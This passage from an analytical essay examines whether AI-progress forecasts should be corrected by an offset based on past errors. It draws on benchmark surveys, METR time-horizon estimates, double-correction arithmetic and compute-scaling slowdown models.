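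The AI Futures Project has published two models that somebody could compare this way. In simulations that keep pace with *AI 2027*, the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is about three working weeks in the old model and about a year in the new one. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so METR could show that both figures are far too high, but it couldn't tell which model was closer if AI systems passed 16 hours.

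## Whether past errors predict future errors

Applying an offset doesn't require explaining past errors, but it works only if forecasters keep making them. Prieto concluded with about 80% confidence that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores. He thought this might not continue, because AI progress might slow down or forecasters might notice that they had been too low and raise their forecasts. He wouldn't have bet on a slowdown, but he thought forecasters had already started to learn from their errors, as he certainly had himself.

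If forecasters in general learned from the surprises of 2022, their later errors should be smaller. The obvious test is a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened in late 2024.

### The forecasts for 2025

In the survey, 421 people forecast AI progress up to the end of 2025. Most of them followed AI Digest on X or read its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

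Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
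| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

The respondents were nearly exact on two benchmarks, somewhat high on one and clearly low on the other two. Epoch AI guesses that many of them didn't extend the existing trend on Cybench, and that others expected AI companies not to publicize high hacking scores because these would bring more scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training their models for that test. Epoch AI agrees and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%.

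The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate only because it mixed forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was around 10% too high. The forecasters learned from the announcement within days, but they slightly overcorrected.

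Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, the outcome fell within these ranges 81% of the time on average, so the people who gave them judged their uncertainty realistically. For revenue, it fell within the range only 58% of the time.

On the revenue question, survey respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 16 / 4.7 = 3.4, and the same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion. So the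 old figure explains nearly half of the miss, measured as a ratio, and faster growth than expected explains the rest. An analyst who doubled the next revenue forecast to offset the whole miss would be correcting partly for a bad starting figure that the next survey may not contain.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings in its safety framework:

| Area | Change asked about | Median probability | Result |
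|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None; OpenAI dropped the category |

The weapons rating was the surprise, because many respondents had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training. They had also argued that AI would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, which seems to have been right. Governments would most like to forecast these three ratings, but an analyst can't get an offset from them. All three events happened, so no finite shift in log-odds would make the probabilities match the results. The results are also only weak evidence of bias, since the forecast chance of all three happening was about 12% (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65) if the events were independent.

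The respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### An offset of 6.6 points, give or take 19

Four of the benchmarks use percentages, so an analyst can average their errors:

(7.1 − 20.0 − 12.6 − 0.7) / 4 = −6.55.

The offset would therefore raise the next forecast by about 6.6 points. To see how far to trust that number, she needs its standard error, which is roughly how much the average would vary if she could repeat the exercise with four other benchmarks of the same kind. The errors have a standard deviation of 12.1 points, so the standard error is

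12.1 / √4 ≈ 6.0 points.

With only four errors, the 95% interval for the offset extends about 19 points (3.18 standard errors) each way, from −13 to 26.

An offset of zero is well inside that interval, so forecasters with no bias could easily have produced these errors. But an offset of 20 points is inside it too, so the survey is also only weak evidence that the bias has gone. If the average and the scatter stayed the same, the analyst would need about 16 independent benchmarks for the interval to exclude zero. The survey's benchmarks aren't independent, since Epoch AI notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath tend to rise along with the other three.

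If she applied the offset anyway, a forecast of 50 would become 57. The 90% range around it, calculated from the same four errors, would run from about 25 to 88, which is too wide to be much help.

Whether the errors of 2022 were a useful guide to 2025 also depends on one OSWorld score, which was corrected after Epoch AI first published its analysis. The score was originally 66.3%, which gives an offset of 5.0 points instead of 6.6. OSWorld is hard to compare over time because its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of them rely on live websites. If the analyst had raised all four forecasts by 11.6 points, the average error from Hypermind's first contest, the typical miss would have risen from 8.5 points to 10.8 with the original OSWorld score, but fallen slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8, with the revised one.

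The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts both expected too little of AI in 2022. AI Digest's readers did well later, but this doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had learned something, because the two groups were different people. AI Digest's readers mostly expected human-level AI within 15 years and followed the subject closely enough to answer a survey about it for fun, so they might have done well in 2022 too.

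The respondents' accuracy on benchmarks also does not show that their dates for human-level AI are accurate. The AI Futures Project remarked that a naive reading of the results puts the world on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median. But respondents who expected it after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI if one of them thinks the tests have little to do with it.

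### The forecasts for 2026

A better test of learning is to follow similar people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel draws on the same kinds of people as its 2022 tournament, and its members could have read about the earlier errors. According to the institute, the best published 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which implies log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every 7.1 months.

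The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by December is what they would have got by extending the 2019 to 2025 trend, with its doubling time of seven months, and ignoring the faster growth since 2024. They may have reached it some other way. A doubling time of four months would have given 6.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the Mythos preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was almost nine-tenths of the rise the experts expected by December, counted in doublings.

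The experts predicted even slower progress when asked for a date. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. An offset calculated from the panel's score forecasts would therefore be too small for its date forecasts, even on the same measure.

Todd (2026), a member of the panel, describes two early mistakes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one. He had also expected benchmark scores to rise by a steady number of points, though a score that has just gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts improved. He expected an 80% horizon of about six hours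 by the end of 2026, roughly twice the panel's median, and in October this still looked about right to him.

But learning from an error on one question doesn't always help with the next. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. He may have overcorrected on revenue, forecasting $225 billion for the leading companies.

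On FrontierMath, the size of the error depended heavily on who made the forecast. In August 2025, Todd expected a best score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. AI systems reached 40% on that date and 94% by September 2026. An analyst using both sets of forecasts would need a separate offset for each, and the panel's would be far larger.

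Ajeya Cotra's forecasts were worse in 2026 than in 2025, although she had reason to be careful. Her 2025 forecasts came third in the AI Digest survey and, by her own account, were a little too high on most of its benchmarks. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she raised her forecast to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up recently. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours.

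METR then estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Measured in doublings, going from five hours to 12 is more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. On 5 March, seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66, so she also considered how Opus 4.6 did on the longest tasks. It had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours.

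An offset based on Cotra's own errors from 2025 would have lowered her forecast for 2026, while one based on errors from the 2022 tournament would have raised it. Her adjustment from 20 to 24 hours was in the right direction, but at about a quarter of a doubling, it was far too small.

In January Cotra had also listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, video and practical organisation were roughly on schedule, and overall AI seemed to be reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count gives a smaller error. If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks by December, or three by mid-August at an even pace. It had managed three,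 or four counting a mathematics result that AI can't yet write up well enough to publish.

Cotra decided not to apply the 30% to 50% mechanically to her forecasts of more extreme events, such as AI taking over nearly all AI research. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Anyone calculating an offset from benchmarks faces the same problem, because forecasters can only be scored on precisely specified questions.

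The AI Futures Project has applied something close to an offset to its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then stretches the remaining dates to match. In February 2026 it put the pace at about 65%. By August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. AI would largely take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%. Some of the change arose because the second estimate left out older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. Whether that or a real change in pace mattered more, the first correction was out of date within six months.

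Other forecasts had been too high the year before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with the 50% time horizon perhaps reaching eight hours by August, but he found growth only about 50% faster than the historical rate. Someone who lowered their forecasts for 2026 in response would have made them less accurate.

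### Correcting twice for the same error

Suppose that forecasters have been 20 points too low in the past. Their old method gives 50 for next year's test, and the best system will in fact score 70. But they remember the earlier misses and raise the forecast themselves before publishing it. An analyst who doesn't know this adds the full 20-point offset:

| Forecasters' own increase | Published forecast | Error without the offset | Error with the offset |
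|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −20 | 0 |
| 5 | 55 | −15 | +5 |
| 10 | 60 | −10 | +10 |
| 15 | 65 | −5 | +15 |
| 20 | 70 | 0 | +20 |

Double correction occurs when an analyst applies an offset to forecasts that the forecasters have already raised in response to the same past errors. Suppose their forecasts used to be 20 points too low, and they have since corrected a share k of that bias. Their new forecast is still too low by (1 − k) × 20 points, and adding a 20-point offset makes it too high by k × 20 points. The offset therefore helps only if the forecasters have corrected less than half of their old bias.

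Forecasters rarely say how much they have raised a number because of past errors, though the AI Futures Project comes close. In spring 2026, its forecasters cut their assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Their stated reasons include new AI systems staying on the faster trend and METR's revised test showing faster growth than the old one. An analyst who then moved the forecast dates earlier because the old doubling time had been too long would be counting the same evidence twice.

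When forecasters give no reasons, the growth rate their forecast implies is a useful clue to their reasoning. In March, Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had a median of just under four months for *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a forecast that implied a doubling time of seven months. If the true figure is four months, multiplying the panel's doubling time by 4/7 would correct it, but the same correction would reduce Manifold's nearly accurate forecast to about 2.3 months.

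Forecasts can also change faster than anyone can recalculate an offset. In February, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which covers the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, gave a 13% chance of a score of 80% or more by the end of 2026. By June, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave the same outcome a 99% chance. An upward offset would have greatly improved the February forecast, but by June there was hardly any room to add one. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many people were reconsidering their dates again after a new METR report.

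An analyst can avoid most of this trouble by applying the offset to a mechanical forecast, such as a trend line with a fixed growth rate, because past errors can't affect such a forecast unless somebody changes the rate. But the forecast then leaves out whatever else the forecasters knew.

### When one doubling is harder than another

Even if forecasters never learn, their bias may change size, because equal steps on the scale may not represent equal gains in ability. Errors in time-horizon forecasts are most naturally measured in doublings, so an analyst who finds that past forecasts were two doublings too low might multiply the next one by four. That correction makes sense only if two doublings represent about the same gain in ability at a horizon of four minutes as at one of 24 hours.

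Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. The two statisticians replaced the line with a flexible curve, f, shared by all the systems:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

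Here p is the chance that a system completes a task, t is the time a person would need, α is the system's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. Because f only has to rise or stay level, we can estimate from the data where extra length makes a task harder and where it doesn't.

They found that the curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one, so moving from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they fitted the curve and the straight line to some of the tasks and predicted results on the rest, the curve was more accurate on all 12 of their measures.

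Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tenfold increase in task length adds one unit of difficulty in the flat region and three units above it. Forecasters expect a horizon of three minutes, and the outcome is 30. Their forecast was too low by a factor of ten, but they underestimated AI's ability by only one unit. If they underestimate ability by one unit again at longer task lengths, their forecast will be too low by a factor of only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. An analyst who applied the earlier offset, multiplying the new forecast by ten, would overshoot by a factor of more than four.

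This matters in practice because an offset would be calculated from errors made during the years when the leading systems passed through the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian estimate a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and by the end of 2025 the longest horizon was around five hours. Some of the rapid growth in between, and some of the forecasters' surprise at it, may reflect tasks that took people longer without being much harder for AI.

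The objection is weaker for errors measured across the whole range. When the researchers plotted their estimates of ability directly, after rescaling, the chart was almost identical to METR's original. The straight line seems to track ability well overall, even though it gives misleading horizons for some systems. So an analyst could measure past errors in units of ability, correct the new forecast in the same units, and then convert it into hours.

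The conversion is still a problem for forecasts beyond the longest tasks in METR's collection, which take about 30 hours. Nobody has measured the curve there, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it stays straight. Cotra suggests it could flatten because a month-long software project is often several shorter tasks joined together, so an AI system that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. If it works even partly, time horizons could rise very quickly with little gain in ability, and an offset taken from earlier doublings would be too small.

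## What a slowdown in scaling would do to each method

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That growth can't continue forever, because the chips, power and buildings already cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If it slows and AI progress slows with it, an offset will keep correcting for the earlier, faster progress. This is probably the most serious objection to offsets, and a little algebra shows how large the error would be.

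### How far an offset would overshoot

The algebra is easiest for something that grows by a steady percentage, such as METR's time horizon, measured in doublings. Suppose forecasters assume that it grows by f doublings a year. In the calibration period, meaning the years whose forecast errors set the offset, it actually grows by g. After h years the forecast error is

fh − gh = (f − g)h,

which is negative if progress was faster than they assumed. Subtracting that error from the next forecast of the same length gives

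fh − (f − g)h = gh.

The forecasters' own assumption, f, has dropped out. The corrected forecast extends the growth of the calibration period, just as a trend line would. If growth then falls to g′, the corrected forecast is too high by

gh − g′h = (g − g′)h.

For an invented example, say that forecasters assume a doubling every seven months, and the calibration period had one every four. Then f is 12/7, or about 1.71 doublings a year, and g is 3. Growth now returns to a doubling every seven months. After two years the offset forecast is too high by

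(3 − 1.71) × 2 ≈ 2.6 doublings,

which makes it about six times too high. If the horizon starts at three hours, the offset forecast is 192 hours and the outcome is 32 hours, exactly what the forecasters would have said without any correction.

The same offset does better or worse depending on how far growth falls:

| Doubling time after the forecast | Two-year forecast without the offset | Two-year forecast with the offset |
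|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 times too low | right |
| 5.1 months | 2.4 times too low | 2.4 times too high |
| 7 months | right | 6 times too high |
| 14 months | 3.3 times too high | 20 times too high |

The two forecasts are equally wrong when growth falls to halfway between f and g, which here is a doubling every 5.1 months. If growth slows by less than that, the offset still helps.

In a forecast of a date, the error makes the warning come too early. A threshold six doublings away takes 42 months to reach at the slower rate. An analyst who multiplies the wait by 4/7, because past waits were that much shorter than expected, forecasts 24 months. A company that relied on this forecast would have its safeguard ready 18 months early, which wastes money but creates no gap in protection.

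The offset would also be slow to recover. A lasting change of this kind is a structural break, meaning that relations estimated on older data no longer hold. If the analyst averages the errors of two-year forecasts from four successive years, the last forecast from before the break stays in the average until five years after the break. A shorter average would react sooner but would be noisier.

### A model that ties progress to computation

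A repaired model can respond to a slowdown straight away if it includes whatever slowed down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a small model of this kind in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

They first assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute. They also assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that experiments take computation. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computation spent on experiments, then

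growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β,

where k is a constant, λ is the return on extra experiments, and β is how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. For A to grow steadily, the top and bottom of that fraction have to grow at the same rate. That happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E, in logarithms. If E starts growing more slowly, growth in A adjusts towards the new rate over a period of months.

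The last assumption is that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research computation. Then everything depends on how fast the total grows:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research computation,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computation rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and OpenAI's research computation both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so within this model γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth in computation halves the growth in time horizons. For example, if computation used to grow fourfold a year and now grows twofold, it has gone from two doublings a year to one, and a seven-month doubling time for horizons becomes 14 months.

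The researchers used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Each family's developer trained models of several sizes in much the same way, so the models within a family differ mainly in computation. The researchers measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted lines with a shared slope to all 30 data points on logarithmic scales.

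The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups, although the points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text. After the researchers adjusted for this, the figure rose to 94.9%.

They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training computation with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. That fits the forecasting model, but the estimate comes from only two families of AI models, neither of which includes reasoning models. The test also doesn't cover the other half of the forecasting model, in which computation for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve.

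For the model's input, the researchers projected computation from OpenAI's spending projections, as the press reported them in September 2025, and assumed that computation per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, growth in computation slows from about 2028. AI would then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

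A slowdown delays harder thresholds more because more of the wait falls after it begins. If horizons double every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that, a threshold six doublings away arrives after 48 months instead of 42, and one eight doublings away arrives after 76 months instead of 56.

In another version of the model, people as well as computation contribute to better algorithms, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing even when growth in its computation slows. Halving growth in computation then reduces growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so this change to the model makes little difference.

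In the other, γ falls as computation grows. This curve fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, but it predicts a delay of seven years instead of two in reaching 50% reliability on one-week tasks. Thirty data points from two model families are a weak basis for choosing between those delays.

The model's most important limitation is that it excludes AI speeding up AI research. In the model, better algorithms depend only on computation for experiments, so adding a thousand automated researchers would make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their forecast as conditional on it. If AI does speed up research, progress could stay fast after growth in computation slows, and their dates would be too late.

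The model also depends on OpenAI's plans, which have since changed. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, the company told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute up to 2030, and a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion. Part of the difference may be definitional, since the second figure includes infrastructure. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, gave a reported figure of $750 billion that same month.

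A rough calculation suggests that the revision matters less than it appears to. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026. If spending then grows by a constant percentage, it must grow about 45% a year to total $600 billion over five years, or about 65% a year to total $856 billion. If a dollar also buys 30% more computation each year, OpenAI's computation doubles every 13 months on the first plan and every 11 on the second. Horizons and computation grew at almost the same rate in OpenAI's past data, so horizons would double about as often. Either plan means much slower growth than before, provided OpenAI keeps to it.

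### Whether computation is slowing

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

On a logarithmic scale, a drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth halves the growth rate. Anyone who applied the proportional rule to chip sales would have expected time horizons to grow half as fast after 2023, but they grew faster. However, the rule applies to a developer's own computation, and the leading developers' computation did not follow the world's.

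Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing power could grow faster than the world's stock because OpenAI took a larger share of it. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, weighted by power.

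A share can't rise above 100%, so this source of growth has to run out. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of world capacity between them, and their capacity grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in world capacity at 2.6-fold in a more recent year. At that rate, their share would reach 80% in a little over three years.

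After that, the companies could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Slowing from fourfold to 2.6-fold growth would cut the logarithmic growth rate by 31%. If time horizons had been doubling every four months and their growth slowed in proportion, they would double every 5.8 months. In the earlier example, that is slow enough for the offset to make the forecast worse. Two years after the slowdown, the forecast would be 3.6 times too high with the offset and 1.6 times too low without it.

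The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. If the companies can keep scaling at the current pace for three more years, the slowdown would not affect an offset on a two-year forecast, but it would make an offset on a ten-year forecast wrong for the last seven years. Most AGI forecasts are long-range, like the ten-year one.

So far the leading developers haven't slowed down. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

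The predicted slowdown also depends on how computing capacity is measured. In the year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, by an Epoch AI measure that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If future models rely more on agents, either to serve customers or in training, a repaired forecasting model that counts only arithmetic operations would predict too sharp a slowdown.

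### Chips, power and building time

Whether the world's supply can speed up again depends partly on how long it takes to build. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's computation adds about a year between planning a project and using the result:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
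| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors don't know what returns to expect, so they are likely to expand in steps and check the results of each step before paying for the next. Longer building times also slow each step. At the growth rate of the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but Epoch AI thought these delays would push that back to about 2035.

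Builders can sometimes work much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Advanced chip factories are harder to build quickly, and chips are already scarce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that memory and packaging, rather than the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

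Demand isn't limiting scaling for now. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' investment at nearly $700 billion for 2026 and reported that even this wasn't buying enough computation to meet demand.

Electricity is harder to assess. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites an estimate from the insurance broker Howden that data centres' power demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025 and projects that it will triple by 2030. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

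Chips also do more with each unit of electricity every year, so computation would grow faster than that. OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in years when its electrical capacity tripled, so its efficiency rose by about a third. If the whole industry did the same, 25% more electricity would allow about 1.7 times as much computation each year. But dividing Epoch AI's threefold growth in world computing for 2025 by the IEA's 50% growth in electricity implies that efficiency doubled, which would allow 2.5 times as much. The two organisations don't count the same facilities, which probably explains some of the gap, but a forecaster still can't tell whether the IEA's projection implies a severe slowdown or none at all.

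The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks. Some developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by building gas power plants next to their data centres. The IEA thinks these could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But these plants need turbines, which are scarce, and a plant that has to run reliably without the grid needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

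Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. They have a point, because power is a small part of the cost of AI computing and developers can afford to pay extra for it. But money doesn't remove every obstacle. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by large technology companies.

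### Money

The limit on funding could take effect more suddenly than the others. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need outside money to keep expanding. The IEA concludes that the pace of building will depend on sentiment in financial markets and on how much investors expect AI to earn.

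If the leading developers use up their headroom, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year to keep those developers' computation growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from there would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

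Revenue is the best evidence that funding for scaling won't run out early. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a company growing that fast can pay for a lot of computation. In its July presentation, as Stan describes it, OpenAI forecast that its revenue would rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that it would spend $278 billion more than it took in over the whole period. If revenue falls well short of that forecast, OpenAI will have to raise more money or build less.

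Progress should continue even if investment stops growing. Suppose the industry installs 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 3 in the second and 9 in every year after that. The total is 13 after three years, then 22, 31 and 40 in the next three. Its annual growth falls from 69% to 41% and then 29%, not counting better chips. An offset's errors would grow gradually in this case, so an analyst might blame the first few on bad luck.

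### Data

A shortage of training data would be harder to build into these models. IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, considers data unlikely to be a serious bottleneck before 2030. That is a single judgement, and it doesn't settle how a shortage would affect forecasts that extend past 2030.

The Llama results are a small example of what a shortage of text might do. Meta used the same text for every size of model, and the largest ones improved less than expected from the trend. If developers ran short of text, they could keep buying chips at the old rate and get less from each one. A forecasting model whose only input is growth in computation would then overestimate progress, much as an offset would. To avoid this, the modeller would need a separate term for data and an estimate of how far developers can replace ordinary text with AI-generated material or reasoning training.

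### Gains that happen once

Epoch AI noted in 2025 that even if a developer's total computation grew more slowly, it could keep making its training runs five times larger each year for another one or two years by moving computation from other uses. If training starts with a tenth of the total and the total grows 2.2-fold a year, training would reach half the total in about two years, and its growth would then have to slow.

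Reasoning training may have produced a temporary gain for the same reason. Developers started with a small amount, so they could increase it quickly without using much more computation overall. If reasoning training starts at 1% of training computation and grows tenfold each year, it will take up all of that computation after two years if the total stays fixed, or during the third year if the total doubles annually. From then on, reasoning training can grow only about as fast as total training computation.

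Suppose time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, then go back to doubling every seven months. Over those two years there are 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, so horizons end up about 11 times as long as on the old trend. That puts AI two years ahead of the old trend, and it stays two years ahead after that.

Whether an offset then works depends on where the forecaster starts. A forecaster who extends the trend from before reasoning training will be 3.4 doublings too low indefinitely, so a fixed offset of 3.4 doublings is exactly right. But most forecasters start from the latest measured horizon, which already includes the gain. If they assume a doubling every seven months, their forecasts need no correction, and adding 3.4 doublings would count the gain twice and make the forecasts 11 times too high.

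This argument is weakest on when the slowdown will come. A developer can find new ways of using reasoning training, such as applying it to longer tasks, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of their computation it takes. People who made the argument in early 2026 tended to expect slower growth that year or the next, but progress in 2026 has so far sped up. Epoch AI's separate, steeper line for reasoning models can't help date the slowdown, because it is equally consistent with a permanent change and a temporary one until the slope falls.

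### Why someone might keep the offset

Defenders of offsets can point out that warnings of a slowdown have a poor record. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on training to grow far more slowly than it did. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that scaling was likely to slow down soon and put growth in OpenAI's spending on computation at 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, it put that growth at threefold. It's too early to call Epoch AI's warning wrong, since most of the delay it described falls in the 2030s. But an analyst who lowered a forecast for 2026 because of that warning would have made the forecast worse.

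In the example with seven-month and four-month doubling times, a two-year forecast that includes the offset will be 2.6 doublings too high if growth slows to the old rate at once. If growth continues at the new rate, a forecast without the offset will be too low by the same amount. The offset therefore gives the smaller expected error unless a slowdown within the forecast period is more likely than not. Showing that growth can't last forever is almost enough to establish this for a forecast to 2040, but not for a two-year forecast.

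A repaired model will also overshoot if the modeller assumes its inputs will keep growing at their old rate. With computation growing at that rate, the model by Whitfill and colleagues puts one-month tasks in 2029, the same year as the trend line. The whole four-year difference comes from entering a different path for computation. The researchers published an online tool that lets anyone enter their own path, which makes the assumption easy to dispute, but users still have to decide which one to use.

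Long construction times give the modeller one advantage. A data centre that will open in 2028 usually has a site, a power contract and orders for equipment well before then, so the modeller can see a slowdown in building and account for it before it affects AI systems. An offset would reflect the slowdown only after the forecasts had gone wrong.

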